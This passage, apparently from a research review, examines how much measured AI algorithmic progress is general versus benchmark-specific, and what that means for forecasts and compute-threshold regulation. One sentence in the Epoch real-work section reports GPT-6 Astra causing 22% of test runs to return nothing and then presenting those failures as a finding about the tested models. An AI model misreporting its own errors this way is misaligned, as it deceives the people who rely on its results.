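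Ho finds the argument plausible and thinks synthetic data and distillation are its strongest part. But he isn't convinced that the numbers support it, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress. When he tried to split up the gains in language models himself, he attributed them mostly to data efficiency, but small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse that result. He also thinks that tuning to benchmarks should make people only slightly more skeptical of fast progress, since models do generalize to some extent.

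Millidge proposed testing this directly by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) ran an experiment much like this in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

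At the largest budget, better data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the sum. Patel and Han say the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, because adding a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the gains overlap when measured in compute. The separate gains multiply to 44-fold, while the joint gain Patel and Han report, 1.57-fold a year, compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap among parts of the transformer.

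The experiment doesn't show how much of the 12-fold gain is general. The Pile, which includes program code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than an older collection of web pages. Patel and Han suggest that much of this material doesn't help with questions in everyday English. The order might well be different on a programming benchmark. They also warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, and that some improvements to model design only help at scales far beyond their experiment.

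Another estimate comes from nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a group of reasoning and knowledge tests but cost about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from more efficient use of the hardware and 8-fold from better data. These figures are guesses chosen to fit the total, but they also make data the largest single factor.

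### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Ho compares two OpenAI models trained with about the same amount of compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model does much better on MMLU. Ho uses the way MMLU scores rise with compute among OpenAI's models to infer that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year. Over five years, that compounds to between 32-fold and about 3,100-fold.

Fine-tuning the models on the same test-like data would probably shrink this gap. GPT-3 was trained before developers routinely added such data to pretraining, and the older models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study gained the most from fine-tuning. The Pythia models of 2022, for example, did no better than guessing on MMLU before fine-tuning. Afterward, their scores followed the same trend with pretraining compute as those of Alibaba's newer Qwen 1.5 models.

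A short round of training on test-like tasks probably wouldn't close the whole gap between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on only about 300 billion tokens, which is too little data for a model that size by later standards. Dividing compute better between model size and data helps on many tasks, so this part of the gain is general. Gpt-oss-20b also reasons at length before it answers, which takes extra compute that the training figure doesn't include. OpenAI trained it partly by distillation, so the comparison also leaves out the compute used to train its teacher model.

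OpenAI never released GPT-3's parameters, so outsiders would have to run the test on an open model of similar age and compute. They could fine-tune both models on the same multiple-choice questions, or score both in the cloze format. If most of the gap disappeared, Ho's two- to fivefold rate would mainly reflect how much better prepared OpenAI's models had become for tests like MMLU.

### Tiny models for one kind of puzzle

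Developers can go much further and train a model for a single benchmark. ARC-AGI (unrelated to ARC-Challenge) is a set of puzzles with colored grids. Each shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In 2025 the company Sapient Intelligence reported that its Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with only 27 million parameters, solved about 40% of the puzzles in the first version of the benchmark. Several language models thousands of times larger had scored lower. Later that year, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung reached about 45% with the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters.

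The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on puzzles that aren't public, and the model scored 32%. The foundation also found that the hierarchical design contributed little, since an ordinary transformer of the same size did nearly as well. Repeatedly refining an answer and training on many altered copies of each puzzle mattered much more.

The model also trained on the worked examples from the puzzles it would be tested on, though not on their answers. When the foundation trained it on those examples alone, its score fell only from about 41% to 31%. Most of the performance therefore came from practice on the test puzzles' own examples.

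The small models can't answer a question in English or write a program, so comparing their compute with a language model's provides almost no evidence about general efficiency. Repeated refinement may still prove to be a general method, as Muon did after it emerged from a competition on a narrow task, but researchers would have to show that refinement saves compute on other tasks too.

### When better data is general progress

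Gains from better data can be general. A filter that removes spam and garbled pages may help with law, medicine and programming at once, in which case it fits the definition of a general gain as well as a residual connection does. Millidge similarly concedes that Llama 2 probably knows more than Qwen3 about internet spam and obscure forum posts. Hardly anyone wants a model for that, so losing this knowledge matters little if the model improves on the tasks people care about.

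Developers can also prepare a model for so many tasks that it becomes broadly useful. Someone who wants help with tax returns doesn't mind if the model is good at them because an accountant wrote thousands of examples. But a forecast of AI capabilities depends on whether those examples also help with tasks nobody has written examples for. If they don't, progress on each new job has to wait until someone pays for the data. Millidge compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, which were built by writing specialists' knowledge into programs piece by piece, and has moved toward expecting advanced AI somewhat later as a result.

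Researchers could measure the general part of the gain by combining the two main experiments. They would train models on each year's data, as Patel and Han did, then give all the models the same practice before testing, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. The tests would need to include held-out tasks that nobody had in mind when choosing the data. If the 2025 data still gave a 12-fold saving on those tasks, the gain would be general. If the saving were only twofold, a factor of about six would be specific to benchmarks like those in OLMES.

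## Can results from many benchmarks isolate general progress?

Outsiders can't retrain most leading models to give them equal practice before a test, but they can compare the models' scores on many benchmarks. If a developer has tuned a model for one benchmark, the model's score on it should look too high compared with its other scores. Researchers can use these comparisons to estimate a capability score, a single number for a model's overall ability. The method works well when developers tune for only a few benchmarks. But if they prepare their models for all the popular benchmarks, the resulting gains look like general ability.

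### One scale for models and benchmarks

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho and four colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind fitted this formula to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ImageNet formula. Each model has a capability and each benchmark has a difficulty, measured in the same units. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Each benchmark also has a slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The slope is steep if the questions are about equally hard, because models then go from failing most of them to solving most of them within a narrow range of capability.

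The formula doesn't use release dates or training compute. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty wouldn't change the predictions, so the team set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0. They also set its slope to 1, which fixes the size of a unit.

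Models released many years apart can't be compared on a single benchmark, because old models fail everything on a hard test and new ones get nearly everything right on an easy test. They can be compared across two benchmarks if other models have been tested on both. Suppose both slopes are 1 and some model scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. Since σ(2) is 0.88 and σ(−1) is 0.27, its capability is 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 3 units harder. An old model tested only on the easy benchmark, with a score of 50%, and a new model tested only on the hard one, with a score of 73%, are then 4 units apart.

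The team left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because those models would have provided weak links. The links are also weak for the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well, and the team thinks the fit overestimates their difficulty.

On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Epoch AI uses the same method to produce its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index. It scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

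### A model that is too good at one benchmark

An invented example shows what happens to a task-specific gain. Three benchmarks have slopes of 1, and earlier results have fixed their difficulties at −1, 0 and 1. Model A scores 73%, 50% and 27%, exactly what the formula predicts for a capability of 0. Model B is better in general, and its developer has also trained it on thousands of puzzles like those in the third benchmark:

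| Benchmark | Difficulty | B's score | Capability implied by that score | Predicted score for B | Residual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −1 | 88% | 1 | 93% | −5 |
| Science | 0 | 73% | 1 | 84% | −11 |
| Puzzles | 1 | 88% | 3 | 66% | +22 |

The three implied capabilities average about 1.7, and the predicted scores are calculated from that average. B's extra skill at puzzles appears as a residual, the difference between the actual and predicted scores.

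Some of the excess still raises B's capability score, which would have been 1 without the special training. (The real method minimizes the squared errors in the scores instead of averaging. Here that would raise B's capability score further, to about 2.25, and leave a residual of only 10 points.) The effect is smaller with more benchmarks. If 19 of B's scores implied a capability of 1 and one implied 3, the average would be 1.1.

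Now suppose B's developer prepares B equally well for all three benchmarks, and it scores 95%, 88% and 73%. Each score implies a capability of 2. The residuals are all zero, so the method counts the whole improvement as general.

The real data contain residuals of the first kind. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicts and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The team takes this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimize for different things. The team had left out systems that developers built for a single benchmark, so the data omit the most extreme task-specific gains.

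### From capability to an efficiency rate

To turn capability scores into an efficiency gain, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* adds training compute and release dates in a second step:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + q

The number k is how much capability rises with compute if the methods stay the same, and q is the quality of a model's methods and data. The team estimated k from models of different sizes that one developer trained the same way. Only three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, had enough data, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so doubling compute raises capability by 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12 units.

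They then subtracted the contribution of compute from each model's capability to get q. Among the most capable models of their time, q rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency gain is the factor by which compute would have to grow to add as much:

efficiency gain per year = exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This corresponds to a doubling time of about 4.7 months, compared with the 8.4 months that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from how well language models predict text. The calculation leaves out distilled models, whose training compute doesn't include the compute used to train their teacher models.

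The central estimate of six depends on several choices, and other reasonable ones give quite different rates:

| Method | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable models, k from the Llama families | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| The same, but following the models with the highest q | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| Most capable models, including distilled ones | 5 | 2 to 40 |
| Most capable models, k from all models together | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
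| Models with the highest q, k from all models together | 3.5 | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| One regression on compute and date | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capabilities | 10 (median) | 2 to 400 |

A gain of 1 means no progress. Much of the spread comes from k, because the rate depends on it exponentially. The yearly gain is fourfold with Llama 2's k of 0.20 and about twentyfold with Llama 3.1's k of 0.12. The team is suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

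Each alternative has a weakness. Fitting k to all models together makes it too high, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and a k that is too high makes progress look slow. The regression on compute and date can't easily separate their effects, because both rose together. Direct comparisons rely on a handful of models. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that fivefold gain every month for a year would give a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

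*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) makes a more basic objection. It compares the Epoch index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Stretching the whole scale evenly wouldn't change the efficiency rate, because k and the yearly rise in q would grow by the same factor and their ratio would stay the same. Uneven stretching does matter, because the team measured k on Llama models and applied it to stronger ones. If doubling the compute adds less capability at the top of the scale than among Llama models, the true rate is faster than sixfold.

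### How much do benchmarks have in common?

A single capability score is useful only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tests this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The method then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

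The first component captured about half of the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for the science questions in GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. It is therefore close to a plain average, and Epoch AI interprets it as general capability.

The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. It gives positive weight to tasks in which a model operates a computer, works in a simulated company or plays the factory-building game Factorio. It gives negative weight to understanding videos, predicting the motion of objects in pictures, and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness".

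Most of the smaller components looked like noise, so the remaining variance isn't all task-specific skill. The size of the first component is also uncertain because many models lacked scores on some benchmarks. Epoch AI filled the gaps using the five most similar entries in the data, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

Rank correlations, which don't need such weighted sums, also show strong agreement. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories. However, Epoch AI warns in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that sparse data over a long period raise these correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Including AlexNet had the same effect in the comparisons of image networks.

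High correlations between benchmark scores could arise in two ways, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In the contingent case, each skill takes separate work, but customers want all of them, so developers work on all of them. The benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. A sixfold yearly efficiency gain would also be real in both, but in the contingent case it wouldn't extend to tasks that nobody had worked on.

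The second component is some evidence for the contingent case. Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, and without separate investment its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence and gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialized training data. Evidence for the deep case comes from Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, who found that benchmarks ranked models more similarly after every model had practiced for each test. If uneven preparation had caused the rankings to agree, equal practice should have reduced the agreement.

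A model's overall score can hide differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 in software engineering. Gaps this small may not mean much, since Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166, two points higher than Lee does.

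The choice of benchmarks affects the result too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that its set of benchmarks probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning. It also notes that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, although the models had not changed.

### Preparation for every benchmark

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looks for signs that developers train for popular benchmarks. It calls a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight major developers had publicly reported a score on it. It estimates capabilities from nine optimized-for benchmarks and again from ten others, all from 2024 or later.

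Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks, equivalent to between two and three months of progress at 0.55 units a year. The difference wasn't statistically significant. About 22% of random splits of the benchmarks gave a difference at least as large.

With so few benchmarks, though, the test could easily miss a real effect. A difference of 0.12 units also isn't negligible, because it equals the effect of doubling the training compute.

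The effect of preparation on the yearly rate depends on whether its benefit grows. If preparation adds 0.12 units to every model, it cancels out when models are compared. If it adds another 0.12 units each year, then q would rise by only 0.177 a year without it, and the efficiency gain falls from sixfold to exp(0.177 ÷ 0.168), or about threefold. Some growth is plausible, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models had received more test-like training than older ones.

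The test also can't detect preparation that helps on both groups of benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is in the optimized-for group, while GSO-Bench, which measures how well models can make software run faster, is in the other group. A developer that trains a model on thousands of programming problems would probably raise both scores. Whether that is general progress depends on how far the skill extends beyond programming.

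Dropping benchmarks at random does not isolate general progress either. Across 100 such trials, the best models' yearly improvement stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of cases. No single benchmark is responsible for the trend, but the trend would also persist if models had been prepared for all of the benchmarks.

### New tests and real work

AlgoPerf's organizers could choose held-out workloads after entrants had submitted their code. Researchers can't do this with published benchmarks, but they can compare capability scores with results on tasks not used to calculate those scores.

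One such comparison uses time horizons. The research group METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long they take a person. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. The score therefore captures something that individual benchmarks often miss. But METR's tasks involve software, and AI developers also work hard to improve their models at software tasks, so this is a fairly easy test of generality.

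Newly written tests reduce the risk that a model has trained on the same questions. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks in fields including chip design, biology, law and finance. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, where its predecessor had also lagged on older benchmarks. OpenAI's lead therefore isn't limited to well-known questions. However, the test's makers chose fields in which they expect leading models to matter most, and developers have good reason to train for the same fields.

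New tasks can also be unrepresentative because they are made deliberately hard. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* says that professionals wrote the tasks for APEX-Agents, a test based on banking, consulting and law, and then used language models to help make them harder. It is unclear how closely the resulting tasks resemble ordinary work.

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 real tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average, though all of their work would still have needed revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then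 presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

A second round in November included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model can therefore lead on benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer expects.

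Paid freelance work is even harder for AI systems. The Remote Labor Index measures how often a client would accept an AI system's work on projects such as product design, video and data analysis. The best system in October 2025 produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, according to *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models complete substantially more.

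Part of the difference between benchmarks and real work may come from how people check the answers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also concludes from early tests that AI can't yet automate such research. Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern in office work, where models did better at programming and data analysis than at tasks that require judgment.

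Most benchmarks contain tasks that are easy to grade, so a capability score mainly measures ability at those tasks. Poor results on real work don't prove that developers inflated the scores by training for the tests. A model could improve at every easily graded task, including ones its developer never considered, and still lack the judgment to plan a research project.

### Ability now and efficiency over time

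These checks measure how good particular models are now, not how quickly the compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen. In the formula for benchmark scores, a poor result on real work can mean that the work has a high difficulty. Office tasks might be 2 units harder than the typical benchmark, and better methods could still save as much compute on them.

To estimate an efficiency rate for real work, researchers would need results from older and newer models on the same tasks, along with the models' training compute. The Epoch tasks don't yet provide this, because both rounds tested recent models and took place only weeks apart. Epoch AI also removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing solved tasks makes sense in a test of what AI still can't do, but doing so repeatedly would make progress look slower than it was.

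A single round of rejected papers can't establish a "growing chasm", because that is a claim about change over time. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with improved models. But even a widening gap in scores wouldn't show that efficiency was improving more slowly on open-ended tasks, because extra compute may also help less on those tasks. For example, newer models have clearly improved on the Remote Labor Index, but we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better methods without knowing how much came from larger training runs.

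## How should a forecaster adjust a rate measured on benchmarks?

Forecasters who suspect that a benchmark overstates general progress usually assume a slower rate than the measured one. Ajeya Cotra made the best-known adjustment of this kind in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report on when AI might transform the world. Hernandez and Brown had found that efficiency on ImageNet doubled every 16 months. Cotra assumed a doubling about every 2.5 years. Over ten years, the two rates give very different gains:

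16-month doubling time: 2^(120/16) ≈ 180-fold

2.5-year doubling time: 2^(120/30) = 16-fold

### Cotra's reasons for a slower rate

Cotra wanted to predict when a developer could train a "transformative model", an AI system whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's summary of her method, she estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020, mostly by comparison with the human brain. She then asked when a developer could afford that much compute. Better algorithms bring the date forward by reducing the compute required.

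Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* quotes Cotra's explanation of her choice of rate. ImageNet is a narrow problem with a simple benchmark, so large groups of researchers can work directly on improving the score. Nobody can do this for a transformative model, because nobody has trained one. The compute needed to train one can fall only indirectly, for instance when an architecture that worked well on images or text also turns out to help. Cotra added that a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control.

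A formula in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows why the need for several advances could slow progress. If a system depends on two processes and their compute costs add up, its overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose both start at 1, so that A is 0.5. If one then improves 100-fold and the other fourfold (invented numbers), A rises to 3.85, a gain of only 7.7-fold. A benchmark that tests only the first process would show a 100-fold gain.

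Cotra's reasons support a slower rate but don't establish how much slower. Besides the ImageNet rate, she had Paul Christiano's summary of the six fields in Grace's study, with halving times from 13 to 36 months. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" and that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the forecast. Over the seven years of the ImageNet measurement, a doubling every 2.5 years gives a sevenfold gain instead of the measured 44-fold gain. In effect, she assumed that a factor of about six wouldn't carry over to a transformative model.

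Erdil agreed that some discount was needed, citing overlearning and fast feedback on ImageNet, but objected that Cotra's wasn't very principled, given how much depends on it. He expected gains across a whole field, such as computer vision or language processing, to carry over better than gains on one benchmark, though still less than the scores suggest. He also advised against basing a forecast on a single number, such as one doubling a year.

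The discount changes Cotra's predicted date less than the ten-year gains suggest, because other inputs also grow. From 2025, she assumed that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years and that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years. Until any of her upper limits apply, effective compute grows by

2^(1/2.5 + 1/2 + 1/2.5) ≈ 2.5-fold a year

With the undiscounted ImageNet rate, it would grow about 3.1-fold a year. A millionfold increase then takes about 12 years instead of 15.

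### Davidson's forecast

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's method to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. He weighted each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020. According to Anson Ho of Epoch AI, Davidson used an argument similar to Cotra's for adjusting the rate of software progress.

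In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson notes that measures of AI capability usually cover narrow tasks. He needed a measure that covered all cognitive tasks but knew of no straightforward one. His model still uses a single number for software quality, which multiplies the compute used for training. If part of the measured progress helps only on benchmarks, the model will count it as progress on every job in the economy.

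A simplified version of his calculation shows how much this could matter. Davidson's best guess was that full automation would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, the transition takes eight years. Davidson thought that software was doubling roughly once a year, which would supply 0.3 of that half order of magnitude. If only half of the software progress, on a logarithmic scale, carried over to the economy's tasks, growth would fall to 0.35 orders of magnitude a year and the transition would take more than 11 years. (This leaves out AI's own contribution to research, which shortens the transition in his full model.)

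### Did Cotra underestimate progress?

Cotra's central date was around 2050. She had moved it to 2040 by 2022, and in 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, judged the original date about twenty years too late. He mainly blames her estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30% a year when the real figure turned out to be about 200%, or a tripling each year. He attributes the gap to her use of AlexNet's accuracy, which was an easy target, because progress is faster on hard ones. Ho cites Alexander's view and says the forecast may have been more than a decade too late.

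By Alexander's figures, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Replacing only the 30% with 200% would have raised their figure to about 8.3-fold, so the algorithmic rate accounts for roughly three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. (Alexander attributes the 30% to both forecasters, but the yearly doubling that Davidson mentions is 100%.)

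Most of Cotra's error came from using ImageNet as the starting point. Even without her discount, the ImageNet rate is 1.7-fold a year, still far below the later rate of threefold. On a logarithmic scale, the discount accounts for about 30% of the gap between her rate and the later one.

The comparison also doesn't show that a discount was wrong. Epoch AI's threefold rate matches the one Ho and colleagues estimated from how well language models predict standard collections of text, which is also a benchmark, though a broader one than ImageNet. Comparing that rate with Cotra's shows that language models improved faster than image classifiers, but not how much of the improvement would carry over to the transformative model her figure was meant to describe. If Cotra had started from threefold a year and halved it on a logarithmic scale, she would have used √3, or about 1.7-fold.

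Alexander also cites John Crox, who put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030 instead of 2043. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion, but the match only weakly supports the higher rate, because many people base their opinions partly on the same estimates.

### What current estimates hold fixed

In February 2026, Ho guessed that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. His estimate includes post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that come after pretraining. He favors lowering the rate only slightly to account for tuning to benchmarks.

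Ho himself finds a tenfold yearly rate hard to reconcile with how little the models' designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so the rate implies a nearly millionfold gain between two fairly similar designs. He thinks better data and scale-dependent improvements explain much of that gain. The evidence on post-training is especially poor. The main published yearly rate he knows of is an informal estimate of threefold from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it.

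*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a higher estimate. It selects models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some capability score with less training compute than any earlier model. A line fitted to these models shows the compute needed for a given score falling by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. One objection is that the result depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which probably used an unusually large amount of compute for their ability, so models that later matched them look very efficient by comparison.

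Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, quotes a range of 3- to 60-fold a year. The low end comes from Ho and colleagues' study of text prediction between 2012 and 2023, and the high end comes from MIRI's recent capability scores. The range therefore reflects differences in what people measured as well as uncertainty about any one rate. Prices add another kind of estimate:

| Estimate | What falls | What stays fixed | Yearly factor |
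|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining compute | Accuracy of text prediction | 3 |
| MIRI | Training compute | Score on a capability index | 16 to 60 |
| Ho's best guess | All training compute | Overall capability | 10 (2 to 50) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware | Score on GPQA Diamond | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Price of running a model | Benchmark score | 13 |

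The last row comes from Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In one of its examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. That is equivalent to more than 80-fold a year, so the rate measured at a single score can be much faster than the average.

The price of using a model can fall even when the compute needed to train it doesn't. Tadepalli points out that prices also reflect cheaper hardware, developers' pricing decisions, and methods that use more compute in training so that the model needs less to run. By one estimate he cites, a developer can cut the compute needed to run a model about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much to train it. Customers would then pay less for the same score, although training took more compute. A forecaster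 might use the 13-fold rate to predict what AI services will cost, but not when a developer will be able to train a particular system.

Similar rates can also describe different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimated halving times: 8 months for training compute, 6 months in a guess by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and 7.5 months based on the price of running open models. The agreement between the first and third doesn't confirm either, because the compute needed to train a model and the price of running one can fall at different rates.

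### Rates in models of AI-driven research

Forecasts of whether AI could accelerate its own development are very sensitive to the rate. Tadepalli's model assumes a fixed amount of hardware and a fixed number of human researchers. For progress to keep accelerating, AI must become able to do more research tasks, and must also become efficient enough at the tasks it can already do. The efficiency condition is

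growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort > 1

Tadepalli's central estimates of the logarithmic growth rates are 0.92 for efficiency (about 2.5-fold a year) and 0.86 for research effort (about 2.4-fold), a ratio of 1.07. Both of the model's conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. The efficiency rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and all the other inputs together account for 24%. AI research keeps accelerating in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress, and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

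Tadepalli's efficiency rate comes from benchmarks, with half the weight on the price of answering GPQA Diamond's science questions. He therefore assumes that efficiency at automated research tasks improves about as fast as efficiency on these benchmarks. If just a tenth of the measured rate doesn't carry over to AI research, the ratio falls to 0.96, which reverses the central result. Efficiency at research tasks could also improve faster than efficiency on the benchmarks, since AI laboratories have strong reasons to improve their models at programming and running experiments.

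*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a related condition:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research, the same kind of ratio as Tadepalli's, is ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1, because efficiency and research effort both grow threefold a year. The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5, estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The condition therefore holds if one more point on the index makes AI research at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, more productive. A rough calculation from Anthropic engineers' own reports gives about 9%, which is probably an overestimate, so the condition doesn't seem to hold yet.

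Other plausible rates change this threshold substantially. With Ho's tenfold rate and the same growth in research effort, the return is ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7%, which is below the estimated 9%. If only half of the threefold rate carries over, the threshold rises to 31%. Research effort has probably started growing faster as laboratories use more AI for coding, which would also raise the threshold.

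The paper also distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities enter its condition for accelerating algorithmic progress. A gain specific to AI research therefore counts in full in a forecast of that acceleration, even if it helps nowhere else. It shouldn't count in a forecast of how soon AI will transform accounting or medicine, unless the faster research produces methods that help there. According to the paper, a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

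### Compute thresholds in regulation

Some proposals for regulating AI would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute. Barnett examines a version in which governments also gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers. Algorithmic progress weakens such a rule because developers eventually need less compute than the threshold to train a dangerous model, so governments have to lower the threshold. The required compute may also become small enough that developers can train the model on groups of chips that nobody monitors.

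How soon a dangerous model could be trained on a single chip depends strongly on the rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose training one takes 10,000 chips today. If the type of chip and the length of training stay the same, one chip will be enough in 8.4 years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and in 2.2 years if it falls 60-fold a year.

Cotra's argument for a slower rate is a poor guide to setting a threshold, because she was asking when a developer could first train a system more capable than any existing one. A threshold also has to stop later developers from reproducing a known capability, and they can use methods such as distillation that save compute only because a stronger model already exists. MIRI's "catch-up" rate is therefore more relevant. A regulator can't disregard task-specific gains either. A method that greatly reduces the compute needed to train a model for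 one dangerous task, such as designing a biological weapon, matters even if it helps with nothing else.

Underestimating the rate of progress is also more harmful than overestimating it. If regulators overestimate it, they will restrict some harmless work, but if they underestimate it, someone may train a dangerous model below the threshold, which Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse. Barnett recommends caution because governments may not be able to tell when they have lost the ability to restrain AI development. For a threshold, this favors planning for the upper part of the range, even if a lower rate is more likely.

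### A procedure for the adjustment

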